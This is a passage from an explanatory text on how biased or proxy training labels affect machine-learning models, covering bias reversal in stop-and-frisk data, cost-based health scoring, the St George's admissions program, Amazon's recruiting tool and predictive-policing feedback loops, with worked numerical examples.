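Suppose that half of the Black pedestrians with a certain record have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and the other half have a 50% chance, and only the officer can tell which is which. Unbiased officers search anyone whose chance is at least 40%, so they search only the riskier half and find contraband in 50% of searches. If bias lowers that threshold to 10%, officers search both halves and find contraband in 30% of searches.

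A developer could train a model on these records to predict any of three things. In the table, *S* is 1 if the officer searched the pedestrian.

| What the model predicts | In symbols | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, R{=}1, S{=}1]$ | 50% | 30% |
| Whether officers searched | $\mathbb{E}[S \mid X, R{=}1]$ | 50% | 100% |
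| Whether officers searched and found contraband, using everyone | $\mathbb{E}[YS \mid X, R{=}1]$ | 25% | 30% |

Rambachan and Roth prove a theorem for each row. As *τ* grows, the prediction in the top row falls or stays the same. They call this bias reversal. The predictions in the other two rows rise or stay the same, which is the familiar inheritance of bias.

The top row falls because a lower threshold brings in people who are less risky than everyone officers were already searching, and this pulls down the average. Write *μ* for the average risk of Black pedestrians with a given record, and *V* for how far the officer's private information moves one person's risk above or below it. The officer searches when *V* is at least *c* − *τ* − *μ*, so the model learns

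$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, R{=}1, S{=}1] = \mu + \mathbb{E}[V \mid V \ge c - \tau - \mu]$$

In the example, the average risk *μ* is 30%, and *V* raises or lowers each person's risk by 20 points. Unbiased officers search only when *V* is at least 10 points, so they search only the riskier half, whose average risk is 50%. Once the officers' bias *τ* reaches 30 points, they search everyone. The increases and decreases then cancel out, and the model's prediction drops to the true average of 30%.

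The second theorem holds because a lower threshold means more searches, so a model of the decision to search predicts more of them. The third holds because extra searches can turn up more contraband but can't remove any that officers had already found. Developers get the third theorem's label when they record a missing outcome as zero, which in effect assumes that nobody whom officers left alone was carrying contraband. Rambachan and Roth note that this practice is common in some medical applications.

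Reversal doesn't make the model fair. Suppose white pedestrians with the same record are the same mix of 10% and 50% risks, and officers always apply the 40% threshold to them. The model then predicts a 50% risk for white pedestrians, however biased officers are against Black ones. With data from biased officers, it predicts 30% for Black pedestrians, although the two groups are equally risky. Searching everyone with a predicted risk of at least 40% would then mean searching all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. With data from unbiased officers, it would mean searching everybody, including the half with a 10% risk. Rambachan and Roth claim only that more bias in the searches makes the model more lenient towards the group that suffered it.

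### Hiring, and a test on New York data

Bias in hiring produces fewer records instead of more, but the reversal still occurs. Suppose half of the Black applicants with a given CV have a 40% chance of doing well in the job and half have an 80% chance, and the manager can tell them apart at interview. A fair manager who accepts anyone with at least a 35% chance hires them all, and 60% do well. A biased manager who requires at least a 70% chance from Black applicants hires only the stronger half, of whom 80% do well. The manager's bias would therefore raise the prediction of a model trained on employees' performance from 60% to 80%, but lower the prediction of a model trained on who got the job from 100% to 50%.

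By the same logic, a manager who lowers the hiring bar for a group to help it will also lower the average performance of the employees hired from that group. A model trained on performance would then score the group lower than if the manager had used the same bar for everyone.

Rambachan and Roth tested the pattern on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They used only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, and deleted some of them to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. They always left half of the cases as searches, but varied the Black share of those searches from 80% to 95%. The officer's stated reason for the stop represented the unrecorded facts. It affected which searches remained, but the final models could not use it.

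As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. The pattern therefore holds in real records with many variables. But because the researchers created the bias, the exercise can't show which way the actual bias of New York officers would push a model.

### What the reversal needs

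Bias reversal occurs only if the decision-maker knows something that the records omit. If officers knew only the recorded facts, they would search either everyone with a given record or no one with it. The people searched would then be typical of everyone with that record, so the prediction in the example would be 30% whenever officers searched at all. Bias reversal also requires selective labels. If the records showed who carried contraband even among people who weren't searched, bias in the searches would not affect the prediction.

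The recorded outcomes must also be accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore contraband they find on white pedestrians, the search results are biased too, and a model trained on them can learn that bias. The next section covers inaccurate records.

The bias must take the form of a different threshold, and this is probably the condition most likely to fail. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on noisier judgements about one group, may lead to other results. Suppose the two groups in the hiring example are equally good, and the manager hires half of the applicants from each. The manager judges white applicants well and picks the stronger half, of whom 80% succeed. The manager judges Black applicants no better than chance, so 60% of those hired succeed. A model trained on the performance of those hired would rate Black applicants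 20 percentage points lower, even though the recorded outcomes are all accurate and the manager hired from both groups at the same rate.

The theorem also requires some recorded outcomes for each group, so it doesn't apply if a manager never hires anyone from a particular group.

The effect of removing race from the model depends on how well other facts, such as the place of the stop, identify a person's race. If they identify it almost perfectly, the model will behave much as if it used race, and the reversal remains. If they don't, the extra searches can change predictions for people the bias wasn't directed at. Suppose bias leads officers to search more Black pedestrians in a mostly white district, and most of those searches find nothing. A model without race would lower its predictions for everyone in that district, so most of the benefit would go to white pedestrians. Allowing a model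 to use race can therefore sometimes reduce discrimination.

### Learning from inconsistent decisions

People are inconsistent as well as biased, and their inconsistency can help a model. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) sets out a theory of this in which a screener reads CVs and decides who takes a job test. There are two types of candidate, and the screener prefers the type that is less likely to pass. Sometimes a good mood or a change in the weather leads the screener to choose the other type instead. These accidents work like small experiments, because they show how candidates the screener would usually reject perform on the test.

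Cowgill's model learns from a label that is 1 if a candidate took the test and passed, and 0 otherwise. Rambachan and Roth's third theorem uses the same label, so the screener's bias lowers the stronger type's score. But Cowgill asks whether the model chooses better than the screener, which it can do even if it inherits some bias.

Let *p*₁ be the stronger type's chance of passing, *p*₀ the weaker type's, and *q* the chance that the screener picks the stronger type when choosing between one of each. The label then averages *q* × *p*₁ for the stronger type and (1 − *q*) × *p*₀ for the weaker. The model always picks the type with the higher average, so it picks the stronger type only if

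$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

If the stronger type passes 60% of the time and the weaker type 40%, *q* must exceed 40%. The table shows three screeners who differ in how often they pick the stronger type.

| | Never | 30% of the time | 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label, stronger type | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| Average label, weaker type | 40% | 28% | 22% |
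| Type the model always picks | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| Pass rate of the screener's picks | 40% | 46% | 49% |
| Pass rate of the model's picks | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Model and screener pick the same type | 100% | 70% | 45% |

If the screener is perfectly consistent, the model can learn only the screener's preference. If the screener is slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the screener, because it removes the accidents that sometimes let a stronger candidate through. With more inconsistency, the model does much better. Less inconsistency is needed when the bias lowers the pass rate more. If the pass rates were 80% and 20%, the screener would need to pick the stronger type only a little over 20% of the time.

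The last row of the table shows a problem with testing a model by its agreement with past decisions. Agreement is perfect when the model copies the bias completely and lowest when it corrects the bias. Cowgill points out that engineers who avoid data that their models fit poorly will avoid the cases where a model could most reduce bias. Expert decisions may also make poor training data, because experts tend to be more consistent, including in their biases.

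Much of the trouble in this example comes from counting untested candidates as failures. In Cowgill's setup, accidents are unrelated to a candidate's ability, so a model trained only on candidates who took the test would learn the true pass rates of 60% and 40% from any screener who sometimes tested both types. But if the screener knew something useful that the records omit, leaving out the untested candidates would bring back the distortions that Rambachan and Roth describe. A developer therefore has to know why people's decisions varied before choosing how to treat the missing outcomes.

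Inconsistent selection also can't fix a biased test. Suppose examiners count only some of the stronger type's passes. If they discard more than a third, the stronger type's recorded pass rate falls below the weaker type's 40%, and the model always picks the weaker type, even if the screener chose entirely at random.

Cowgill's argument is theoretical, and how well it applies depends on where the inconsistency in decisions comes from. Differences between screeners who receive similar candidates are as useful to the model as one person's changing moods, and the bail studies in the previous section used such differences between judges. But if all the screeners share a firm prejudice, they may vary a lot in how they treat grades and hardly at all in how they treat race, which leaves the model few chance exceptions to the prejudice to learn from.

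### The admissions program at St George's

The admissions program at St George's copied the staff's decisions without using any measure of how well students did later. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, wrote the program to save time and make the screening more consistent. He adjusted its rules by hand until the scores matched his colleagues' choices, a process that a learning algorithm now automates.

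According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the human assessors both graded the applicants in 1979, and their grades closely matched. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. About three quarters of applicants got no further, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

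The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. When some staff noticed these rules in an internal review, Franglen replied that the rules came from past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986.

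The school accepted the Commission's findings, so the main facts are well documented, but the number of people harmed is less certain. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Nobody seems to have measured whether the program was more or less biased than the panel it replaced. If Cowgill's argument applies, Franglen's wish for consistency may have made matters worse, because an inconsistent panel would occasionally have interviewed the kind of applicant the program always rejected.

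Comparing St George's with other schools would not have exposed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of such names among applicants, which the schools did not have. The program's written rules gave the Commission much clearer evidence, since they specified how many points an applicant could lose because of their name.

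The program's overall agreement might have been high even with a perfectly fair panel. Suppose that, of 2,000 applicants, 60 wrongly lost their interviews and 60 others took their places. The program would have made 120 wrong decisions and still agreed with the fair panel 94% of the time.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a more famous example, but the evidence is weaker because almost everything known about it comes from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

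By 2015, according to these sources, Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed". Amazon edited the programs to be neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

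Amazon declined to discuss the tool's technical problems and said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied on them alone. The sources also gave a reason for closing the project that was unrelated to gender: the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

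Dastin attributes the bias to ten years of CVs that came mostly from men, but that can't be the whole explanation if the models learned to predict whom Amazon hired. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and Amazon hires 10% of each. The word "women's" would then be as rare in the CVs of the people hired as in those of the people rejected, so a model that compared the two groups would not learn to penalise it. The penalty could have arisen if recruiters had hired a smaller share of the women, or if the models had only learned what a typical past CV looked like. Dastin does not say what label the team used, so we can't tell which of these happened.

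The case also doesn't show that women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. Cowgill notes that a model can put a negative weight on a group and still help it, if the people it replaces penalised the group more heavily. Amazon published no comparison between the tool and its recruiters. The reports are good evidence that a company with strong engineers can build a biased tool by accident, but poor evidence about how human bias gets into one.

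### Why agreement with people can't reveal their bias

When the same people's decisions are used both to train a model and to test it, as at St George's, a fairer model can score worse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each would make good students. The panel interviews 40 of the good men, 30 of the good women, and nobody else.

A model that copies the panel exactly would have an accuracy of 100% when measured against the panel's choices, but it would find 80% of the good men and only 60% of the good women. A second model that chose the same people plus ten more of the good women would find 80% of the good candidates in both groups, but its measured accuracy would be 95%. An auditor who treated the panel's choices as correct would count those ten women as false positives and might conclude that the fairer model was biased in favour of women.

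Collecting more of the same decisions would not remove the bias, and testing the model on decisions held back from training would not reveal it, because those decisions would contain the same bias. Methods that equalise a model's error rates across groups would also fail if they counted every disagreement with the panel as an error, because a model that copies the panel already has equal error rates by that measure.

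The comparison needs correct answers that don't come from the people whose bias is in question. A school could ask an independent panel to spend much longer assessing a random sample of applicants, then compare the share of each group's good candidates that the model identifies. For the copying model, this would show a gap close to the true 20 percentage points.

### Measuring a person's bias with a model of that person

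A small set of better labels can also reveal the bias of each person whose decisions went into the training data. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to do this even if the better labels cover entirely different cases. The method takes advantage of the tendency of models to copy bias:

1. Train a separate model to predict each person's decisions.
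2. Adjust each model's thresholds so that, in every group, the number of people it selects is the same multiple of the number the person selected.
3. Run the models on the small set of cases with better labels, to estimate what each person would have decided.
4. Compare the true positive rates of the groups.

The adjustment is there because training can add bias of its own. A model of a recruiter might select too few women simply because it had fewer examples to learn from, and without an adjustment the recruiter would get the blame. If *c* is the multiple, the theory gives

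$$\text{person's gap} = \frac{\text{model's gap}}{c}$$

Suppose the model selects 80% as many men and 80% as many women as the recruiter did, so *c* is 0.8. On the cases with better labels, it selects 64% of the good male candidates and 48% of the good female candidates, a gap of 16 points. The estimate of the recruiter's gap is then 16/0.8, or 20 points.

A simpler approach would be to treat the majority view among many people as correct, but Dong and colleagues point out that this fails if the people share a bias. If nine of ten recruiters undervalue women, the majority view will too, and the one fair recruiter will appear biased.

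The researchers tested the method on four public data sets, covering income, credit card defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions. The personal details were real, but they simulated the correct answers and the decisions. In one set of tests, ten simulated decision-makers found about 95% of the true cases among men and between 54% and 90% among women, so the actual gaps ranged from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points, for two of the data sets when 20% of each group were true cases. The columns give the number of better labels for each group.

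| Method | Readmissions, 100 | Readmissions, 400 | Credit, 100 | Credit, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of each person | 8.1 | 5.0 | 12.9 | 8.9 |
| Compare selection rates | 15.2 | 15.2 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Predict correct answers from the better labels alone | 13.7 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Confident learning | 24.6 | 24.6 | 22.2 | 22.7 |

Confident learning, a standard technique for finding wrong labels, did badly because it assumes that errors are random among cases with the same correct answer, while bias makes them more common in one group. Comparing selection rates also did badly, even though both groups had the same share of true cases, which should favour that approach. The new method was usually the most accurate, but on the credit data with 100 labels per group it was no better than a model built from the higher-quality labels alone.

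An average error of 5 points is small enough to identify the most biased of these decision-makers, but too large to tell whether someone has a gap of 5 points or none. The error is this large partly because the sample is small. If 20% of people are true cases, 100 labels per group include only 20 true cases in each, and the true positive rate is estimated from those 20. But the same labels work for every decision-maker, whereas checking each recruiter directly would mean paying experts to review a fresh sample of that recruiter's past cases.

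The conditions for the mathematical guarantee are harder to meet. It assumes that the researcher has chosen the right form of model for each person's decisions, and that the model's prediction contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the person's decision already contains. That is doubtful for a recruiter who overlooks useful facts in a CV or relies on an interview impression that nobody recorded. Dong and colleagues broke the assumption about the form of the model in their simulations, and the method still worked fairly well. It still needs a test on real decision-makers whose bias researchers have measured in some other way.

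The method also works only if the better labels are less biased than the rest. Dong and colleagues suggest getting them from a panel of senior recruiters with no time pressure, since pressure can make biases worse. This would help with a recruiter who relies on stereotypes when rushed, but it would do little about a prejudice that the senior recruiters share. At St George's, a more careful panel of the same staff might have marked down the same names. Students' later exam results would have been a more independent check, but only for the applicants the school admitted.

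## Recorded outcomes that misstate the real ones

A medical school can avoid copying its staff's prejudices by training a model on students' exam results. Many developers have no such outcome to train on, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they want to predict. A court that wants to predict who will commit a crime has records only of whom the police arrested. For a hospital that wants to predict who will be seriously ill, the easiest figure to get is how much each patient's care cost.

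A model can predict a proxy label accurately and still be unfair if the proxy understates or overstates the real quantity more for one group than for another. This can happen even when the records contain no mistakes. For example, a hospital bill can be correct but still be a poor measure of how ill someone is.

### A health programme that chose patients by cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

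In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

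At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, according to laboratory results and vital signs. These measurements are important because a count of conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people with less access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses.

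The gap arose because Black patients generated less spending than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may also need transport, childcare or time off work to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care.

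Checking the racial mix of the selected patients would not have exposed the problem. Black patients were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. But the tool might have seemed to favour them, because they made up 17.7% of patients above the automatic cut-off and only 11.9% of the whole sample.

### Equal need, unequal spending

A small example shows how accurate predictions of cost produce this result. Two groups of 1,000 patients have exactly the same illnesses, but each condition leads to $3,000 of spending in group A and $2,000 in group B.

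| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | 850 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The programme has 200 places, and a model predicts every patient's cost perfectly. A cut-off of $10,000 fills the places with 150 patients from group A and 50 from group B. The 100 patients in group B with four conditions fall below the cut-off, while the 100 equally ill patients in group A get in. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions and chose at random among those with four, each group would get about 100 places.

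An auditor who checked calibration against cost would find nothing wrong. Among patients with a predicted cost of $12,000, those from both groups go on to cost $12,000. The auditor would find the bias only by comparing their health, because those from group A have four conditions and those from group B have six. If *R* is the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of conditions, then at that score

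$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, A] = \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, B] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, A] < \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, B]$$

The real tool had the same pattern. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year, and care for white patients cost $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Leaving race out of the model did not prevent this, because past spending already reflected the difference.

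### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
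| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the model predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. Predicting cost was standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools by how well they did it.

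The study's most quoted result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise. The researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These replacements relied on the patients' actual health, which no model has in advance. They also went in one direction only, so sick white patients below the cut-off never got a place. The 26.7% is a better guide to the Black share that a new label could produce.

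Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Having a person make the final decision was a weak safeguard here, even though the doctors could see information from each patient's records.

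The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version.

New York's financial and health regulators identified the product, which the study had not named, as Impact Pro, developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, they told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Their letter said that the discriminatory results were unlawful in New York whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance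 regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

### Why more data can make a model worse

Finding a better label is harder in criminal justice, because nobody keeps a full record of crimes. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study which found that police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher proportion of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where people sped equally often.

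Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy, such as arrests standing in for crimes. Developers usually assume this can't happen because the model will ignore whatever is useless. But if two people have the same arrest record and only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. They are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses the neighbourhood will give them a higher score.

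To put numbers on this, imagine two districts with 100 residents each. In both, 50 people commit one offence every year and the other 50 commit none. Police catch 80% of offenders in the first district and 20% in the second. After a year, 60 people in the first district and 90 in the second have no arrest on record. The following year goes like this for them:

| People with no past arrest | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
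|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 90 |
| Commit an offence | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
| Police arrest | 8 (13%) | 8 (9%) |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district will rate the first group as riskier, although the second group is far more likely to offend. If the police used it to choose 60 people with clean records for extra supervision, they would choose everyone in the first column, only 10 of whom are offenders. Without the district, the model couldn't tell the 150 people apart, and a random 60 would include about 20 offenders.

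The theorem in the paper covers the general case. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *X* for the information the model already has, *Z* for the extra information, and *Ŷ* for the prediction that uses both. The extra information changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\hat Y \mid X)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(\hat Y, Y \mid X)]$$

The first term measures how far *Z* moves the predictions for people who otherwise look the same, and it can't be negative. The second measures whether *Z* moves them towards the truth. If *Z* moves them away from the truth on average, the error must rise. For all 200 people in the example, the first term is 0.015 and the second adds 0.004, so the error increases from 0.231 to 0.250. The model with the district would still look better when measured against arrests.

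Random mistakes in the label don't cause this problem. The paper shows that if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra information generally helps, as developers assume. Whoever chooses the model's inputs therefore has to know first how the records were produced.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county to test how including an area's level of policing affects predictions of offending. They had real data on new arrests but had to simulate new offences. Including the level of policing made the predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The data can't show which is true, so the test illustrates the choice but doesn't settle whether to include the level of policing.

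The health data provide a better test because they include a direct measure of need. The researchers trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data that protects patients' privacy. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, leaving out demographic facts and past spending. For every size of programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients. Removing the inputs reduced the harm even though cost was still the wrong label.

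### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers rarely know how many labels in real data are wrong, so they sometimes add errors themselves. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed a growing share of one group's positive labels to negative in seven public data sets. In the income data, for example, they relabelled some high-earning women as low earners. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

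They compared this with underrepresentation, where the training data contain too few people from a group, which many researchers and regulators treat as a main cause of unfair models. In the most extreme version, they removed the group from the data entirely.

The table gives the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points. The second column shows how well the other data predict who belongs to the group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One data set appears twice because the researchers tested it for both sex and marital status.

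| Label and disadvantaged group | Group revealed by other data | Original labels | 20% flipped | All flipped | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 | 29 |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 | 28 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Skin condition, dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
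| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Employed, non-white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Across the eight tests, the average gap rose from about 15 points to 21 when a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, and to 39 when all of them were wrong. Leaving the group out barely changed the average gap and significantly widened it in only two tests, both comparing women with men.

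Flipping a fifth of the labels can matter this much because many decisions are close to the cut-off. If women with a 60% chance of a high income have a fifth of their high-income labels changed to low, the model learns a chance of 48% and, with a cut-off of 50%, classes them as low earners. Women with a 90% chance are still classed as high earners, because the chance the model learns for them falls only to 72%.

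The model also has to identify the group before it can treat its members differently. After all the labels were flipped, the gaps were largest in the four tests where other data best revealed the group. In the reoffending and employment data, the group was harder to identify, so the false labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups. A small gap in those rows doesn't mean the false labels did little harm.

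Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training may be better than including it. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight tests. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across the repeated runs. The only clear improvement was 13 points, in the test on unmarried people. This is weak evidence for excluding anyone, though it is a good reason to check labels before collecting more data.

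Excluding a group can work only if what the model learns from everyone else also applies to that group, which won't always be true. Daneshjou and colleagues, for example, had to train skin disease software on more varied images to close the gap in its performance between light and dark skin.

The experiment has two other limits. The researchers flipped labels at random within a group, while real errors probably cluster, for instance among patients who live far from a clinic. They also used the original data as the "unbiased" test data. For the reoffending test, those data record arrests, which are only a proxy for reoffending, so the model's measured fairness depended on a proxy even before the researchers flipped any labels.

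### How patrols can create their own evidence

Some systems change the records they later learn from. Predictive policing software, for example, uses past crime records to suggest where to patrol, and officers on those patrols then add new records.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal crime, but because of past patrols, the police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day they send their only patrol to one of the districts, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the records.

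1. The patrol spends 60% of its days in the first district.
2. It is equally likely to find a crime on any visit, so 60% of the new records come from the first district.
3. After 100 more crimes, the records stand at about 120 and 80.
4. The software again recommends spending 60% of days in the first district.

The new records seem to confirm the old ones, and the police never learn that the districts are the same. If the patrol instead went every day to the district with more records, the totals after 100 crimes would be 160 and 40.

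Kristian Lum and William Isaac drew wide attention to this problem with *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and found that it was spread fairly evenly. But the drug arrests recorded by police were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

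Lum and Isaac then gave the records to an algorithm that the company PredPol had published. It would have subjected Black residents to extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They also simulated police finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

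The study is good evidence that the drug records were a distorted measure of drug use. However, a national survey may miss local differences, and police also arrest people for selling drugs, not only for using them. The study simulated the loop and assumed the 20%.

### How far the loop can go

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing mathematically, using an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents one recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the patrol goes. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

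When two districts have equal crime, the first district's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, the share will probably settle somewhere between 50% and 69%. If they start with only 3 and 2, it could settle almost anywhere from 19% to 93%. More patrols don't bring the share closer to the correct 50%.

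Unequal crime makes the result more extreme. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B, and *x* is B's share of patrols, then B's share of new records is

$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}$$

B's share of new records is larger than its share of patrols unless B already has all the patrols or none. If patrols start evenly split, 52.4% of new records come from B, so B gets more patrols and then an even larger share of the records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although a fair split would give it 52.4%.

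The shift of patrols toward B can take a very long time. If the police use only the last six months of records, B's odds of a patrol grow by about 10% every six months, and B would take about 11 years to reach 90% of patrols. If they keep every record and start with 100 in each district, B would reach 90% after about 3.5 trillion recorded crimes. The shift is much faster when crime rates differ more. In simulations with Oakland data, where estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in another, the urn sent all patrols to the first area within 1,000 days, although the correct share was 56.7%.

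Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places where no patrol is present. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, district A should get 47.6% of patrols, but it gets none in the long run if the data contain only crimes that patrols discover. If residents' reports have equal weight, the paper's equations give A 46.4%. For the two Oakland areas, the same equations give the first about 60% of patrols, when it should get 56.7%.

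These figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends partly on how much people trust the police. If residents of one neighbourhood rarely call the police, reports will understate its crime, and giving reports more weight won't correct that.

### Evidence from real patrols

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. It told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drugs out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's website, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This reply answers the second objection better than the first,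 because drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police. Most reports of them probably start with an officer, whereas a burglary report usually starts with the householder.

The main field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the algorithm in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst. Which of the two it was varied at random, and the officers did not know.

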